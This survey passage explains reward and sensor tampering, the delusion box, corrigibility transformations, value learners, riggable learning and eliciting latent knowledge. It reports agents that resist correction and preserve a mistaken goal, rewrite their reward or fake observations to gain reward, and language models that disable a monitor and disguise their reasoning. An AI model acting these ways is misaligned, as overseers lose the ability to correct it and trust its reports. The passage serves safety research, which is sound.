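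Under all three assumptions, the only reason a realistic planner can have to influence its later function is to preserve it. An ignorant planner has no reason to influence it at all. This second result requires only the private and state-based assumptions, because an ignorant planner doesn't plan to observe its later functions.

The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. The function isn't private if others can read it, as the sponsor could read the chess program's code. It isn't uninformative if a user's reactions reveal something. For example, a realistic warehouse robot might alter its own function slightly to see how quickly somebody corrects it, because a quick correction would show that the staff are in the building and can open a locked door. The state-based assumption fails for the chess program that valued whatever number its server sent. That number depends on the later function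 $\Theta_t$, which restores the direct chain from action to function to reward for both planners.

Even when the assumptions hold, designers have to choose between a planner that resists both their corrections and intruders' tampering and one that accepts both. The ignorant planner is simpler to program, and some common learning methods may produce it unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends towards the ignorant kind and some variants of SARSA towards the realistic kind. Both methods estimate the value of actions from experience, but Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever it does in practice. SARSA uses the action the agent takes next, so its estimates include the effects of a later change in behaviour.

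### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the planners in a small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects into a goal area. The board has two rocks and one diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. Each of these two numbers is stored on its own square, and the agent flips a number's sign by stepping on its square. A user stands on another square and resets the function to the intended one (+1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks) whenever the agent passes. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting square, which has a wall to its right, so the short route to the objects crosses the user's square.

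A received-reward planner sets both numbers to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. A realistic planner walks around the user, leaves the numbers alone, and gathers the rocks. An ignorant planner heads for the rocks by the short route, which crosses the user's square. Crossing it gives the planner the corrected function, so it gathers the diamond instead. The scores below are for each step after the agent has finished.

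| Planner | In the goal area | By the original function | Received reward | By the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received-reward | Two rocks, one diamond | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Realistic | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Ignorant | One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that does what the designers want receives the least reward. The realistic planner does worst by the intended function because it is good at keeping a mistaken function from being corrected. The ignorant planner's success depends partly on the layout. It neither avoids the user nor looks for them, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks. If a square holding one of the numbers had been on its route, it would have flipped the number.

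On the same board, whether an agent is tampering depends on what people count as the reward function. Without the labels, the board is a game in which some squares change the score, and a player who uses them is just playing well. The received-reward planner's use of those squares counts as tampering only because the designers intended them to be off limits.

### Tests with agents that learn

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea on a variant of this board. The reward function initially rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could push a word that switched the reward to rocks. A standard learning agent soon found the word and earned more reward. The current-function agent learned two value functions, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and at each step used the one that matched the current reward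 function. It earned less reward than the standard agent but collected more diamonds. The test favoured the current-function agent, because the engineers had given it a readable description of its own reward function and a separate value function for each of its two possible goals.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a version for agents that have to learn what they value. Such an agent stores its experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and trains on them repeatedly. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the original agent's current reward model and value function to score how each copy would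 behave. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. This applies the realistic planner's reasoning to learning, because the agent uses its current standards to judge what it would become.

On a rocks-and-diamonds board, each diamond earns +1 per step and each rock −1 until the agent presses a switch, after which each rock appears to earn +10. An ordinary learner finds the switch and gathers rocks. With the new method, a copy of the agent learns from the +10 experience and starts pushing rocks. The agent's current reward model gives that behaviour a low score, so the agent discards the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, agents using this method never saw the true reward but performed nearly as well as agents trained on it.

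The method depends on the agent first having experiences that contain no tampering. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these on boards where tampering was impossible. On one of their boards, 300 steps of this preliminary training were enough for every run, and without it the method gave no protection. Their guarantee also depends on this training. If the agent's estimates of long-term reward are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, it rejects any experience that would lower the true total by more than $2\varepsilon$, but nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small. A simpler agent that just froze its reward model after the preliminary training matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so most of the protection came from the older idea of keeping the present reward function. The copying mattered where the frozen model contained errors.

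Their board has no user. If someone honestly corrected the reward function, the corrected rewards would also surprise the agent, and a copy that learned from them would also score badly by the old standards. The method would therefore tend to discard the correction.

Language models have occasionally tampered with their reward functions too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to, though in less than 1% of cases. The review calls the training artificial, but neither retraining the models against cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Rare tampering matters more in systems that improve themselves.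 *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that these systems keep the changes they make to the code that runs and tests them, so a corrupted test carries over into later versions and the damage can build up.

### Goals that leave room for correction

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even an agent with a kind goal wouldn't accept correction if it regards that goal as settled. An agent that wants everyone to be well off has no reason to destroy humanity, but the people who can override it are only a small part of humanity. Suppose that 1,000 overseers could stop an agent that serves 8 billion people, and that the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally. Even if it could prevent them from interfering only by ruining their lives completely, total welfare would fall by one part in 8 million. The agent would do this if it thought their interference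 would probably reduce welfare by more. The argument assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected, and Clark acknowledges that nobody knows how common such agents are.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes building acceptance of correction into the agent's goal. An agent is corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid changes that people make through designated channels. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off to the side disables these requests. Penalising the agent for refusing a request gives it a reason to press the button first, and rewarding it for accepting gives it a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

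The transformation first lets the agent refuse any request at no cost. There is then no point in spending effort to prevent requests. Next, it calculates how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused, and rewards the agent by that amount whether or not it refuses. Finally it adds a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting. In symbols, the new reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

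$$R_C = Q_G(s, a \text{ with refusal}) + \delta \cdot [\text{1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses}],$$

where $Q_G$ is the expected total reward under the original goal $G$. The agent maximises this immediate reward and nothing later.

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, pressing the button on the way reduces that by 1, an agent that accepts requests has an even chance of being shut down on the square, and $\delta$ is 0.1.

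| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent with the original goal does best by refusing requests, while an agent with the transformed goal does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action can't tamper with that reward. Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't reduce performance up to the first request. The proof assumes that the value assigned to an outcome doesn't depend on which goal the agent has, and that the same action has the same effects in the world whatever the agent's goal is. These conditions are close to Everitt and colleagues' private and state-based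 assumptions.

The ignorant planner accepts changes because it plans as if they would make no difference to its later choices. Hudson's agent can be fully aware that changes would affect those choices. But it has no reason to avoid blocking requests if doing so leaves it no worse off, so the designers have to make sure that blocking always leaves it worse off. It might also block requests as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone sends one.

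Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt included a warning that a monitor would read the models' reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the prompt gave the ordinary goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When it described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests in about 90% of cases, as expected, because the transformation does not change the original aim. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but it is an open question whether training on transformed rewards would give a language model such a goal.

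### Planning to learn the right function

All of these agents treat their function as complete until somebody replaces it. An agent could instead treat its function as only partly known, and a correction would then be useful information. Clark's argument includes this exception: an agent that is uncertain of its goal prefers to defer to people if its uncertainty is well calibrated and they act fairly rationally.

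Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, which introduced the observation-utility maximiser, also proposed an agent of this kind, the value learner. It has many candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability, $P(U \mid h)$, in the light of a history $h$. It chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The value learner scores each future it considers using the beliefs it would hold by then about the right utility function.

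The essay *Value learners & wireheading* uses an example to explain why a value learner has to look ahead in this way. A drone is bringing someone a sandwich and considers it equally likely that they are at home or at work, but it can ask. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and asking subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges by its present utility function, an even mixture of "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the workplace", either destination is worth 0.5. It scores a delivery made after asking with the same mixture, which gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it doesn't ask. A value learner predicts that asking will reveal which function is right and that it will then satisfy that function completely. It therefore scores asking at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and asks.

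The rule $P(U \mid h)$ is a fixed part of the planner, and the inner sum in the formula is just a function of the history. A value learner is therefore a current-function planner with an unusually complicated function, and has no more reason to rewrite its rule than the can-collecting robot had to rewrite $U$. But it can choose which history comes about. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether the agent would gain from a magic button that rewrote people's brains. The agent would gain if its rule takes whatever people say as evidence of what is good.

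The essay also finds that value learners work badly with shortcuts such as a limited planning horizon. Suppose an agent looks only three years ahead. Its successor a year from now will also look three years ahead, and so will give weight to a fourth year that the present agent ignores. The present agent would therefore prefer a successor that looked only two years ahead, which gives it a reason to limit its own future planning. This is time-inconsistency again, and it arises even though nobody has changed the utility functions.

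### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can influence its own learning to get a convenient result. In their example, a child can ask either the mother or the father which career to pursue, and will adopt the one that parent recommends. The child will get 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor". The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

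If the child believes that the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some assignment of reward functions to possible worlds, $P(R \mid \mu)$, such that the agent's beliefs about $R$ always follow from its beliefs about which world $\mu$ it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

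If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the expected result. The child asks the mother, and would do so even if it lost 2 points by seeing her and none by seeing the father. Both a future banker and a future doctor would have done better to keep the 2 points, but the child chooses the mother because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable learners in general will accept a guaranteed loss according to every reward function they are learning about.

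Suppose instead that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child can't favour either career in expectation, so the process is unriggable, but no fact about the world settles the right career, since the two parents might disagree. Such a process can still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is assigned its colour by a coin toss and should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps them, it is equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one. However, a designer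 can't assume that an agent's beliefs cover such a set.

### Direct learning and the counterfactual function

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to keep the learning process out of the agent's control. In one, direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended function, $\Theta_*$, which it can't observe, and treats what people do and say as evidence about it. The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person knows the reward function and the agent infers it by watching the person act. In the diagram, every chain from the evidence to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions. If versions of the three assumptions hold for the evidence, the agent can gain only by making the evidence more informative, as with the fuel gauge. In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers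 the diamond. Unlike the ignorant planner, it succeeds wherever the user stands.

A direct learner has to work out, for each future, what it would have learned by then. An easy mistake in programming one is to make a best guess at $\Theta_*$ from the evidence so far and score all futures with that guess. This produces an ignorant planner, which, like the sandwich drone, doesn't account for what it will learn.

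The larger difficulty is that the agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it can't learn from experience how reliable its evidence is. The designer has to supply both a prior (the agent's initial belief about $\Theta_*$) and a likelihood (the probability of each piece of evidence if a given function is the right one). Suppose the gridworld agent starts out 90% confident that the designers want rocks, and the user says "diamonds". Under a likelihood in which users are right 99% of the time, the agent's confidence in diamonds rises from 10% to about 92%, and it switches to gathering diamonds. If users are right only 60% of the time under the likelihood, its confidence rises to about 14%, and it goes on gathering rocks despite a valid correction. One common likelihood is based on the assumption that people are roughly rational, so that they choose better actions more often. Everitt and colleagues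 point out that this likelihood doesn't describe evidence that the agent has tampered with.

The other method uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer specifies a safe policy, such as "go to the user and stay there". For each plan, the agent predicts the states the plan would lead to and what the reward function would have become if the safe policy had been acting instead. It then scores the predicted states with that hypothetical function. Manipulating the user wouldn't change this function, because in the hypothetical case the user interacts only with the safe policy. In the gridworld, the agent works out that the user would have asked for diamonds, and gathers the diamond. The designer doesn't have to write a likelihood, because the agent can observe users to learn how they update reward functions, as long as they would behave the same way in the hypothetical case.

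However, the agent may ignore a correction that people make only because of something it actually did. For example, a robot might flood a basement, and its owner might then tell it to stop using water. The robot may ignore this order because the owner would not have given it if the robot had followed the safe policy, which would not have caused the flood. Both methods can also make an agent too eager for information. It might interrogate its user to learn what the user wants more quickly, and the theory doesn't rule this out.

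Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would plan to learn about its scoring function, but it would plan as if the learning process itself never changed, just as an ignorant planner does with its scoring function. It would anticipate ordinary corrections, and it would have no reason to resist if the learning process went wrong and people replaced it.

### An agent whose choices help to set its standard

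Direct learning depends on the agent being unable to influence the intended function. That assumption can fail for Demski's agent, which is uncertain of its utility function because it has to estimate what an idealised society would decide. A simulated copy of the agent might take over that society's deliberations.

Suppose the agent expects honest deliberation to produce a demanding goal, of which it could achieve only a tenth. If its copy took over the deliberations, the copy could make the society choose to leave everything as it is, a goal the agent could fulfil completely. When the agent treats its decision as a decision for both, it scores the takeover at 1 and honesty at 0.1. No arrow in an ordinary influence diagram shows this problem, because the agent's actions don't physically cause the society's verdict and are linked to it only because the agent and its copy make the same decision.

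Current-function planning protects the stored instruction, "do what the society would decide", but that instruction only describes a utility function, and the agent again seeks a high score from whichever function fits the description. Demski's remedy is for the agent to ignore its influence on its own estimate. *Value learners & wireheading* similarly suggests predicting how values will be updated with a model that leaves out the effects of the agent's actions. The model doesn't have to be accurate to remove the agent's motive to influence those updates. The drawback is that the agent, like the ignorant planner, has to plan with a model of itself that it could discover is wrong.

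## Scoring observations, beliefs or the state of the world

If a planner's scoring function takes observations as its input, the planner ranks plans by the observations it predicts, and false observations can score as well as true ones. The planner can therefore choose plans that produce false observations, even if it accepts every correction to the function or never changes it. This is why the cleaning robot that kept its program still held a picture in front of its camera.

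### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and an agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: something it does in the world, and a program for the box to run. The world produces an observation, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program.

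The four agents compared are modelled on AIXI and differ in what they value and how they weigh the future. Each agent has explored enough to think that the box probably exists.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
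| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can by some distant step | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward agent's choice depends on how sure it is of the box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $r$ the average reward per step that it could earn honestly. If it programs the box to output 1, it can expect at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. If it ignores the box, it can expect $r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

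$$P > P r + (1-P), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly has a threshold of 2/3, and one that earns 0.9 has a threshold of about 0.91. Both estimates are biased towards honesty, so the agent may switch before reaching them. If its honest reward is below 1, the threshold is too, and the agent can reach it by testing the box until it is nearly certain.

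The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It applies a fixed function to its observations, as a current-function planner does, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose that the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the function has $n$ steps, and that achieving the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. Faking it is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and achieving it at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

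$$P > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

If a robot's goal is to see the view from a mountain, and it could display the view in 3 steps or climb the mountain in 10, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. This agent needs far less evidence than the reward agent did, even though it isn't pursuing a reward signal. If climbing took as few steps as displaying the view, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would give the robot no reason to choose the display.

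The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can't learn much from pictures it has made itself. It aims to minimise the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit its experience. Suppose it starts with eight possible worlds that contain a box and eight that don't, each with a probability of 1/16. Experiments with fake pictures can at best establish that there is a box, which leaves eight worlds with a combined probability of 1/2. By looking at the world behind the box, the agent can narrow these down to one, with a probability of 1/16. Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

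They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best design for a general AI. This solves the problem only for designers who want nothing but knowledge. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to mop a dirty floor if it could learn more from that floor than from a clean one.

### How a reward agent becomes a survival agent

A reward agent that deludes itself may not become harmless, because it can fake the reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, because they have to replace the observations they would otherwise learn from. This might make them harmless, much as drug users often lose the ability to look after themselves.

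Ring and Orseau worked out what the reward agent would do with these abilities if the environment could also overwrite its code. They compared it with a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their simplest case, the environment can change the agent's code only by replacing it with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output only 0. An intact agent can then get a reward of 1 at every step, and a simpleton always gets 0. Since the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, the best reward agent behaves just like the best survival agent, and threats to its code are the only events in the world that still affect its score.

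For the two agents that blind themselves, survival and delusion conflict because fake observations hide real dangers. They might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but that alone doesn't achieve its goal, because it must still gather information.

These results are arguments about idealised agents, labelled "statements" rather than theorems. The survival result also assumes that the box needs no resources to run. If it needed electricity, for example, the agent would have to protect the box's power supply as well as its own code.

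### Rewards that read the whole history

Everitt and colleagues recreated the same problem on their rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent now sees only four squares near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time it visits, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

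In their influence diagrams, which trace how an action can lead to a reward, the observation $O_t$ depends on the state of the world and the condition of the sensors, $\Theta^O_t$. Sensor tampering follows the chain $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. They therefore claim (Claim 6) that an ordinary reward-maximising agent may have a motive to tamper. Planning with the present reward function doesn't break this chain, because no step in it changes the reward function.

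A robot has to be able to turn its head, so not every change in what its camera sees is tampering. Input tampering is defined as moving the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features outside its intended range. The definition has to include these features because a camera with a picture in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, but an image of a clean floor no longer means that the floor is clean.

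An agent that steers using the same camera that feeds its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear. That reason disappears if designers give the reward function separate sensors to keep it independent, because the agent can then block those sensors without losing any information it needs.

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser scores complete histories, including the agent's own actions. His answer to the delusion problem was that a good utility function would discount observations from sensors the agent had tampered with. On the board, such a function could subtract four diamonds because the history records the agent's four visits to the fake-diamond square. According to Claim 7 of Everitt and colleagues, if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the tampering problem, because the function can be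 written to give reward only while the agent follows that rule. On this board, it would reward an agent that goes one step up, then right, and then stops.

That proof shows that a suitable function exists but doesn't help a designer find one. A designer who already knew the correct actions could program them directly instead of writing a reward function. A useful function must identify success however the agent achieves it, so it must also detect tampering that nobody anticipated. It must also be protected from the agent, because it can't penalise an agent that has already replaced it.

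### Hibbard's model-based utility

People often care about things they can't currently observe. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the example of some dogs that were out of sight while Hibbard was writing. Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen, and judged from this that they were reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to avoid anything that would make their beliefs about them less accurate.

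Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the model of the world that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$, which is higher for simpler models, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would have produced the history. The agent then scores what the model implies about the hidden states of the world:

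$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

Each $z$ is one possible sequence of hidden states. The function $u_{q_0}$ scores that sequence, and the sum weights each score by the sequence's probability.

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples amounts to a guessing game. Suppose a lamp stands in a closed room, and a coin toss every four minutes decides whether it is on or off. Every minute, the agent predicts whether the lamp will be on or off a minute later, and it scores 1 if the prediction matches the lamp's actual state. The agent watches the room through a camera, but it can also make the camera show anything.

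With an honest camera, the agent learns the result of each toss and wins the next three bets. It has to guess the result of the toss itself, so its average score is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

If the agent fakes the camera's image all the time, it loses track of the lamp and scores only 0.5, so it leaves the camera alone. If the reward function had compared the agent's bets with the image instead, the agent could have made the image match its bet every minute and scored 1.

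The agent protects its camera because it needs information to act well. But Hibbard notes that an agent with a perfect model of a world without chance events no longer needs to look. If the lamp followed a timetable that the agent had learned, the agent would have no reason either to fake the image or to avoid faking it.

Hibbard acknowledges arguing by example and offers no proof that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. The paper's result on self-modification rules out only one way an agent could delude itself, which is by rewriting its utility function.

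The method also needs some advance knowledge of the world. The designers write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so they have to describe what they care about and let the agent find the matching part of the model. The goal "John Smith is healthy" works only if the model contains something that corresponds to John Smith and to health, and the agent identifies it correctly. Otherwise the agent has no goal or the wrong one.

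### When the world model changes

Everitt and colleagues call this approach belief-based reward. The reward function receives the agent's belief, $B_t$, and observations matter only as evidence for that belief. But the meaning of a belief depends on the world model that encodes it. For example, a model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), with a reward function that gives a high score when the first number is high. After further training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The function would then give this same belief a low score, and the agent would start pushing diamonds out of the goal area.

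A change to the world model therefore acts like a change to the goal, and the ignorant and realistic planners respond to it as they did to a changed reward function. Claim 8 is that a realistic planner may have a motive to preserve its world model, or to make sure that any update comes with a matching change to the reward function. Claim 9 is that an ignorant planner has no motive to influence the model if it also doesn't expect to treat later models as evidence about the world. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

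An agent's motive to preserve its world model could interfere with the learning it needs to do. Suppose engineers want to retrain a robot's vision so that it can tell glass from diamonds. A realistic robot might resist if the retraining would scramble the input to its current reward function, even though the retraining would make it better at finding diamonds.

Even a stable world model helps only if it contains the relevant facts and the reward function can interpret it. Both conditions can hold on the board with the taped pictures. The agent sees the diamond clearly at first and can clear its view later, so tracking the real diamond's location helps a model predict future observations. If the tape could never come off, the real diamond would not affect any future observation, and a model trained only to predict observations could stop representing it without making any errors.

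### Preferences in active inference

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over what the agent expects to encounter. The designer can define these preferences over observations or states, so the framework includes both designs compared so far.

It uses two quantities with similar names. Variational free energy fits the agent's beliefs to what it is observing now. If $q(s)$ is the agent's belief about the state and $p(o, s)$ is its model of how states and observations go together, the variational free energy is

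$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)] = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)] - \ln p(o).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another, and it is 0 when they are identical. The agent has already received the observation, so $\ln p(o)$ is fixed, and the agent can reduce $F$ only by moving its belief towards the one that the observation supports. This step doesn't involve any preference about the future.

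Expected free energy ranks plans, and the agent favours plans for which it is low. With preferences $\tilde p(o)$ over observations, the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the difference between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty, $H$, that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the state. Ambiguity is high when the agent works in the dark with a noisy camera, and zero when there is a photograph in front of the lens, because the agent then knows exactly what the camera will show.

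The designer puts preferences on states by replacing the risk term with $D_{KL}[q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(s)]$ and leaving the ambiguity term unchanged. Suppose the cleaning robot's mopping succeeds 80% of the time, the picture always produces a clean image but leaves the floor dirty, and effort carries no penalty. Ambiguity is 0 for both plans, so the table shows only risk. For state preferences, this risk is calculated only from the condition of the floor.

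| What the robot prefers | Risk of mopping | Risk of the picture | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean image, with probability 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Picture |
| A clean image, with probability 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.11 | Mopping |
| A clean floor, with probability 0.99 | 0.43 | 4.61 | Mopping |

In the second row, the robot mops even though its preferences are only about images, because expected free energy gives credit for information as well as for preferred observations. The robot doesn't know whether mopping will work and can find out through the camera, whereas it would learn nothing from the picture. This gives it some of the knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to delusion, but that resistance fails once its preferences are strong enough, as in the first row.

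A robot with preferences over states rejects the picture because it predicts that the floor behind it will still be dirty. This requires a world model that represents the floor and the picture separately. If the model treated every clean image as a clean floor, the robot would predict success from the picture and choose it, whatever form its preferences took. The designer also has to know which variable in the model represents the floor, which is Hibbard's matching problem again.

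### Asking a world model what it knows

That variable may be very difficult to find in a large neural network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A world model predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks the plan whose predicted video the second model rates highest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* identifies this design in a footnote as what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation, so the SmartVault is a current-function planner.

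The search might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The world model has to account for the tampering to predict the resulting video correctly, but the people see only a diamond on its pedestal. Extra cameras make such plans harder to find but don't rule them out. A capable enough system could also incapacitate a human inspector and write the inspector's report itself.

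Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the world model whether the diamond is still there. They imagine adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the world model's internal calculations. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. But two different reporters would pass this training:

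- A direct translator converts what the world model has worked out into human terms. For example, it might look up the diamond's coordinates and report whether they lie inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so they score the same if the training data contain no human mistakes. If the data do contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. When a plan fools people, the human simulator outputs that the diamond is safe, so the search can choose that plan.

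One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that an observer doesn't think of, a reporter that simulates the observer gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives right ones. However, a reporter that reasons with human concepts but checks every weakness a person could think of would also give right answers in training, and it could still miss a theft that used a method no person would understand.

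Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This standard is deliberately strict, so a method they reject might still work on most real systems. In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either solving the problem or explaining clearly why it is hard.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a limit on what feedback alone can achieve. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's model of the world. They show that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to train for honesty.

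Suppose engineers check short programs for bugs and train a model on their verdicts, all of which are correct. The model could learn to predict whether a program has a bug, or to predict what an engineer would conclude. Both rules score perfectly in training because they differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineers, and the training data included none of these. Friedl and colleagues prove that if graders would make mistakes anywhere outside training, a method that treats all fully capable agents alike may produce one that imitates the graders. If the graders also make mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent imitates the graders.

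The theorem for perfect feedback shows that the outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. It doesn't cover methods that distinguish between agents with the same behaviour, such as a preference for simpler networks or rewards computed from a trained model's internals. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Translating between their concepts, which worried Christiano and colleagues, would therefore be an additional problem.

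In a measurement-tampering test, every sensor indicates success, and a detection method has to separate the real successes from the cases in which something falsified the readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends using such cases to test new techniques for controlling how models generalise, and argues that researchers can do much of this work with existing AI systems. It also suggests training an agent and measuring its success more directly. That could be a harder test than sorting a fixed set of cases, because an agent in training can come across false readings that the detector misses.

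### Graders who see only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings a second set of beliefs into the reward. People compare examples of an AI's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the AI trains on that function. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when the graders see only some of the behaviour. Let $\vec s$ be everything that happened, $G(\vec s)$ its true value to the grader, and $\vec o$ the part that the grader saw. If what happened fully determines what the grader sees, the standard method learns to score

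$$G_{obs}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s\,'),$$

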